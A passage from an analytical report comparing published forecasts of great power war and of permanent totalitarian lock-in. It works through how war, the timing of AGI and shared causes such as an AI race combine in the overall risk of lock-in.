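| Metaculus | Third world war | 2026 to 2050 | 22% | 1.1% |
| Stevens | United States and Russia | 2025 to 2050 | 13.5% | 0.6% |
| Peterson and colleagues | United States and Russia | Ten years from 2025 | 20% | 2.2% |
| Peterson and colleagues | United States and China | Ten years from 2025 | 29% | 3.3% |

The scholars' estimate of the yearly risk of war between the United States and Russia is almost four times the forecasters'. The way Peterson and colleagues asked their questions may explain some of the gap. They asked roughly half the scholars whether China would use force against Taiwan in the next year, and 5% said yes, 59% said no and 36% didn't know. They asked the other half how likely this was on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average answer was 30. A 30% risk every year would mean a 97% chance over a decade.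 People probably choose numbers nearer the middle of a scale when they are unsure, which may also have raised the scholars' figures for war with Russia and China, since those are averages too.

The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* surveyed 447 strategists and forecasters from 72 countries in late 2025. About half were American, and roughly three-quarters were over 50. More than 40% expected a world war within ten years, similar to the 40% in the Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025). Seventy percent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force. But the share of people who expect a war is different from the chance of one, since if all 447 had put the chance at 40%, none would have answered yes.

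Days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, *TRIP Snap Poll 24 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) found that 45% of American scholars thought the war made a Chinese attack on Taiwan within five years more likely, while 5% thought it made one less likely.

Yan (2026), a prominent Chinese scholar, predicts in *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* that the next decade will bring intense competition between the two countries, much of it in AI and other digital technology, but a low risk of direct war.

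Forecasts of great power war can depend as much on how "great power" is defined as on the forecasters' judgment. Barnett (2020), in *When will be the next "Great Power" war?*, asked Metaculus forecasters when any two of the ten largest military spenders would be at war. The question closed in April 2024 because such a war had already started, presumably between Russia and Ukraine, whose military spending had soared. A similar question that defines great powers by economic output, population or a permanent seat on the Security Council has a median answer of 2045.

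### Estimates of lock-in

Few people have tried to estimate the chance of totalitarian lock-in, and they have not all estimated the same thing.

In his 2022 essay, Clare considered only what might follow a great power war. He gave a 1% chance that a totalitarian state would then take over the world, and a 1% chance that its rule would be permanent if it did. Together, these put the chance of permanent totalitarian rule after such a war at 1 in 10,000. He counted the rule as permanent only if nobody in the world could live by different values or hope to do so later.

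The 80,000 Hours profile of stable totalitarianism covers every route to it over roughly the next century. It puts the chance that technology makes entrenchment possible at 25%, the chance that some leader or group tries it at 25%, and the chance that they succeed at 5%. The product is about 0.3%, and the profile describes the risk more loosely as below 1%. Unlike Clare's figure, this estimate includes a regime that entrenches itself in one large country.

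In 2008, Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. If that risk were the same in every century, it would be about 0.5% a century.

| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| poppinfresh (Clare) | Permanent totalitarian rule of the whole world after a great power war | To 2100 | 0.01% if there is a war |
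| 80,000 Hours | Lasting totalitarian rule of the world or of one large country, by any route | About a century | 0.3% |
| Caplan | Totalitarian world government that lasts at least a thousand years | Emerging within a thousand years | 5% |

According to 80,000 Hours, Caplan would lower his estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall during the next thousand years, and raise it to 25% if the number fell to one. These figures are consistent only if he thought the chance of the world ending up with a single country was at most 20%, since 20% of 25% already equals his overall estimate of 5%.

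War could reduce the number of countries if one conquered others. It could also increase the number, as the First World War did by breaking up several empires.

### What AI progress has changed

Clare wrote in February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT. His 1% for permanence now looks like the weakest of these inputs. If Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right that AGI could keep an institution's goals fixed for millions of years, a totalitarian world government with AGI would have a much higher than 1% chance of lasting, provided it kept its AI under control.

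80,000 Hours' 25% estimate for the technology also looks low. Coding agents already do much of the work of AI engineering, and IFLScience's *450 experts predict what the world will be like in 2036* reports that 58% of respondents to the Atlantic Council's survey expected AGI by that year. Raising this input to 80% and leaving the other two unchanged would bring the total to 1%.

AI progress has a less obvious effect on the chance that a bid for lasting power succeeds, because it would give better tools to both a would-be world ruler and its rivals. Clare's 1% estimate for a takeover after a war depends partly on whether AI can defeat several nuclear arsenals at once, and nobody has shown that it can. Caplan worried more about genetic screening than about AI, and gave no estimate for a world with AGI.

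### Combining war and lock-in

Let w be the chance of a great power war by 2100, a the chance of lock-in if there is one, and b the chance of lock-in if there isn't. Then

P(lock-in) = w·a + (1 − w)·b

Making great power war more likely raises the overall probability of lock-in only if a, the probability of lock-in given such a war, is greater than b, the probability without one. People who worry that war leads to lock-in often argue that a is higher than it looks, but they also need to compare it with b. Even without a great power war, a country can fall to an AI-enabled coup, or a dictator can capture an international authority.

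These numbers illustrate the formula and are not a forecast. With Clare's 2022 figures, w is 0.35 and a is 0.0001, so the war path contributes 0.000035, or about 1 in 29,000. If the chance of permanence rises from 1% to 30% and nothing else changes, a becomes 0.003 and the war path contributes about 1 in 950.

Now suppose that b is 0.005. The total risk of lock-in is

0.35 × 0.003 + 0.65 × 0.005 = 0.0043

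or 0.43%. If diplomats could rule out war completely, the risk would rise to 0.5%. Avoiding war would make lock-in slightly more likely, even though it might save hundreds of millions of lives.

An increase of only 0.07 percentage points in the risk of lock-in would be a poor reason to want a war. In 2022, Clare put the chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War by 2100 at about 10%, and the chance of one that causes human extinction at between 0.1% and 1%. Even the bottom of that range is larger than the extra risk of lock-in.

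The result also depends on treating 0.3% as the whole of a. Clare's calculation covers only a totalitarian victory, but a country that has been through a great power war can still have a coup later. Suppose that a fraction s of the peacetime risk survives the war. Then, for small risks,

a ≈ 0.003 + s × 0.005

War raises the risk of lock-in if more than 40% of the peacetime danger would remain afterwards (s > 40%). If the war wrecked the AI industry for decades and left several strong, suspicious powers, s might be 20%. The risk of lock-in with a war (a) would then be 0.4%, which is lower than the risk without one (b). If the war left most governments and AI programmes intact, s might be 80%, and a would be 0.7%. None of the published estimates addresses how much of the peacetime danger a war would remove.

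Combining the published figures without this step misleadingly makes war look like excellent protection against dictatorship, mostly because the two estimates count different routes to lock-in and different kinds of lock-in. If 80,000 Hours is right about 0.3% overall and Clare is right about 0.01% after a war, b has to be almost 0.5%, roughly 46 times a.

### Why the numbers are weak

Two wars a century for five centuries is only about ten wars. If wars happen independently at a constant rate, that count is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about one to nearly four per century. Most of these wars also took place before nuclear weapons existed, and some before steam engines.

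No totalitarian regime has lasted a century, and none had AGI, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the chance of permanence. Clare warned that his inputs could easily change by a factor of ten. If both inputs to his lock-in estimate were wrong by that much in the same direction, the probability could be as high as 1 in 100 or as low as 1 in a million. Several academics he consulted disliked the model, partly because it left out feedback, such as new weapons making countries more hostile to each other.

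Expert judgment does not fill the gap very well. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2016) examined political forecasts from 1988 and 1997. Accuracy fell faster with time on the topics where specialists had no advantage even in the short run. When the researchers recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had happened before 2022, the specialists' advantage disappeared, so a good record of predicting that no catastrophe will happen can depend on a single event not happening.

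War and lock-in may also share causes, so a could be greater than b even if war had no effect on lock-in. As an invented example, suppose that a fierce AI race and a calm world are equally likely. The race brings a 60% chance of war and a 1% chance of lock-in, while the calm world brings a 10% chance of war and a 0.1% chance of lock-in. In both worlds, the chance of lock-in is the same whether or not war breaks out. The overall chance of war is 35%, and the chance of lock-in is 0.87% among futures with a war and 0.38% among those without one. Preventing a war would not reduce the risk of lock-in here, because the race raises the chances of both, but someone who saw only these totals might conclude that it would more than halve the risk. Comparing a with b therefore shows whether preventing war helps only if both describe the same world, with and without a war.

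The timing of a war may matter more than any of this. A war before AGI might destroy chip plants and leave the winner unable to make its rule permanent, while the winner of a war after AGI might have the means to do so. Suppose the chance of lock-in is 0.1% after an early war and 1% after a late one. If the 35% chance of war consists of 30% before AGI and 5% after, the chance of lock-in through war is 0.08%. If it consists of 5% before and 30% after, that chance is about 0.3%, nearly four times as high, although war is no more likely.

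Hardly anyone has forecast AGI and world war together. On Metaculus, only 36 forecasters answered *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* They gave a 10% chance, and the question does not separate wars before AGI from wars after it. Respondents to an Atlantic Council survey leaned towards AGI arriving by 2036, and more than 40% expected a world war by then, but the results do not show which they expected first.
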